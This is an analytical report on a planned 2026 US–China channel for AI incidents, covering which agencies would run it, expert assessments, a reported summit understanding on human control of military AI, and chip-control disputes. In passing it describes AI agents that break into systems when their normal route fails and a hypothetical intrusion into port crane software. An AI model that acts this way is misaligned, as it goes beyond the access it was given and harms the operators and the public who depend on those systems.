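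Until the channel opens, American officials who needed to tell China about a port accident would have to improvise. They could call the embassy in Beijing, use the defence telephone link, look up China's entry in the UN directory if it has one, or ask Bessent to call He. The last option might work best during office hours, since the two men know each other and can reach their presidents, but both are very busy and might not be available.

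#### Expert assessments

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the system could become the first US–China mechanism designed specifically for AI crises. Sun thinks the two governments don't need to trust each other first, because the system rests on vulnerabilities they share. Sun would like it to include named points of contact, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures, so that each side can establish facts and intentions early.

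George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, considered the New York meeting a success because both sides promised to keep talking, but he expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". More sensitive subjects, such as AI weapons and the copying of models, could then come up at later meetings.

Sun is more persuasive about facts the recipient can check, such as network addresses. But a statement that no American agency was involved is much harder to check, so some trust would help. Chen's point applies even better to the wider dialogue, where each side would describe its own weapons or security tests to a competitor.

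Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, thinks both countries could easily set up a notification system but questions whether they will use it effectively. Lim and Kok raise the same question in light of earlier US–China hotlines, and point out that the plan gives private companies no role. This omission seems to be the most serious practical weakness after the undefined trigger, because governments depend on companies to tell them about accidents.

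Other analysts valued the summit mainly for the working groups it set up. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports their view that these groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That hope is reasonable for disputes that unfold over months, but in a sudden incident a working group would help only if it had already agreed on who answers an urgent call.

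### Why the Treasury leads

The State Department and the White House ran the US side of the 2024 AI talks. In 2026 the AI dialogue became part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry says that the New York exchange took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also covered it as part of the trade talks.

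This arrangement has advantages. The trade talks already have staff, a timetable and results that both presidents want, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. The Geneva talks had none of these and lapsed after one meeting. The officials in charge are also more senior. The head of a foreign ministry department led the Chinese side in 2024, whereas He Lifeng is a vice-premier. A vice-premier would be well placed to approve a receipt rule before any crisis.

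The main drawback of holding an AI dialogue inside the trade talks is that it may stop when they do. The two governments had still not completed the tariff cuts in November, and the future of their tariff truce was uncertain. If either side walked out over tariffs, the AI delegates would have no separate meeting to attend. The arrangement also makes it easier to bargain across the two subjects. Washington kept chip controls out of the alert system it offered, but the same negotiators may discuss both AI accidents and market access.

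Another problem is that the relevant expertise lies outside the Treasury. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the State Department runs the nuclear risk reduction centre. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions that Bessent had voiced differences between the Treasury and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over AI chip restrictions. Bessent played them down, but the Treasury would need Lutnick's department to judge almost any technical notice.

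A good channel is still possible, because the Treasury can negotiate the terms and let another agency run the line. The civilian hosts that Elmgren and Koh proposed would also still be possible. The danger is that the Treasury keeps the line by default. A notice about intruders in a crane system might then go to an official who works on tariffs and would have to find an engineer before acting on it.

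### Before and after Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue now had a broader agenda than in September. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said that the upcoming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

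Exchanging information about testing could make a channel more useful. If laboratories in both countries tested whether agents break into systems when their normal route fails, a Chinese engineer reading about the freight company's agents would recognise the behaviour. But such an exchange would be harder to negotiate than a contact list, because test results can show a competitor what a model can do.

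Before the September talks, a commentary from Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy urged both governments to act quickly and with a clear purpose. They have struggled to keep their purpose clear. In May Bessent wanted to keep models from non-state actors, in September he wanted to warn of national security threats, and in November he also wanted to compare tests. These aims are broadly compatible, but only the warning system needs a duty officer, a template and a deadline. The governments could easily neglect it in favour of subjects that are more interesting to discuss.

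#### Two accounts of the same meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. The account translates Trump's "super intelligence" literally but uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's remarks, so the two leaders apparently still had different names for the subject.

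The Chinese account contains nothing about the incident channel or about AI in military decisions. The news of a military understanding came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had reached one. His remarks, as AsiaOne quotes them, describe at least two different rules:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

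The first rule would cover a drone boat that fires on a small vessel, or software that automatically attacks an intruder's servers. The second would probably permit both, since neither is a major operation. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which is closer to the second rule. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a screen is involved in each decision but has little control over it.

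*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that the two countries need mutually acceptable red lines on AI and nuclear weapons. A remark in a television interview falls far short of establishing one.

Biden and Xi's 2024 Lima statement on human control covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it in the same words. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader and rests on one American official's account. Beijing may have agreed to it but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have read a specific promise into Xi's general remark about human control. The Lima statement makes the second explanation slightly more likely, because it shows that Beijing is willing to publish such a commitment once the wording is settled.

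#### A bilateral channel without global rules

The Trump administration wants to talk to China about AI without agreeing to international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China has long favoured a larger role for the United Nations.

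An incident channel suits both positions. It puts no limits on AI models, so Kratsios has little to object to, and it gives Xi the coordination he asked for. American opposition to regulation could still weaken the channel, because if the US government won't require companies to report AI accidents, it will often have nothing to share through it.

### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had estimated that it would happen two months after the New York talks, or about 20 November, the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen. But the Chinese account of that meeting doesn't mention a session between the AI delegations, and neither does the report of Bessent's interview the next day. The delegates may have met quietly, the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or the round may have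 been delayed. No date, list of delegates or summary had become public by early December.

There is no evidence that the channel is in operation either. In November Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it, and *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) described it as a plan. The delay was not yet a bad sign, because only ten weeks had passed since the September summit. Washington and Beijing were still planning to test their cybercrime hotline nearly nine months after announcing it in 2015. An AI channel is more urgent, though, because companies are releasing more capable agents every few weeks.

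Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reports before the meeting focus on trade, especially the unfinished tariff cuts and the truce. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. Any progress on the channel is therefore more likely to come from the presidents' own meeting than from the G20 as a whole.

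In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The channel would fit well in such a plan, but neither government has said it will be included. In Miami, it would be more useful for the two governments to name the two offices that will host the channel than to issue another general statement about human control.

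### Chip controls and accusations of copying

The talks have continued through several quarrels. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The companies had allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew about it. Beijing called the accusation "groundless", but Bessent and He still met in New York twelve days later.

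On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xi received Trump three days later as planned. In a television interview afterwards, Bessent defended the restrictions, called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and announced the military understanding.

Export controls had taken over much of the conversation in Geneva two years earlier. Beijing kept talking in 2026 despite tighter controls, which suggests that it now sees more value in the AI talks, the trade deal that comes with them, or both. The trade deal may well be the larger reason. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip curbs, the incomplete tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could still strain the relationship.

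These quarrels were also less sudden than the events that ended contact in the past. The accusations and chip rules were part of a dispute that had run for years, and both governments had time to prepare a response before their next scheduled meeting. China cut military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and refused a call over the balloon, both sudden public affronts. An incident that stopped a port would be more like those events. Beijing would have to decide within hours whether to answer a government it might be about to accuse of an attack. Its attendance at a summit arranged months earlier is little evidence of how it would choose.

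A smaller incident would be a better first test of the channel. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about unintended actions by its agents. If one of those organisations, or the next one it notifies, is in China, the two governments could send the notice through the new channel when nothing urgent depends on the reply.
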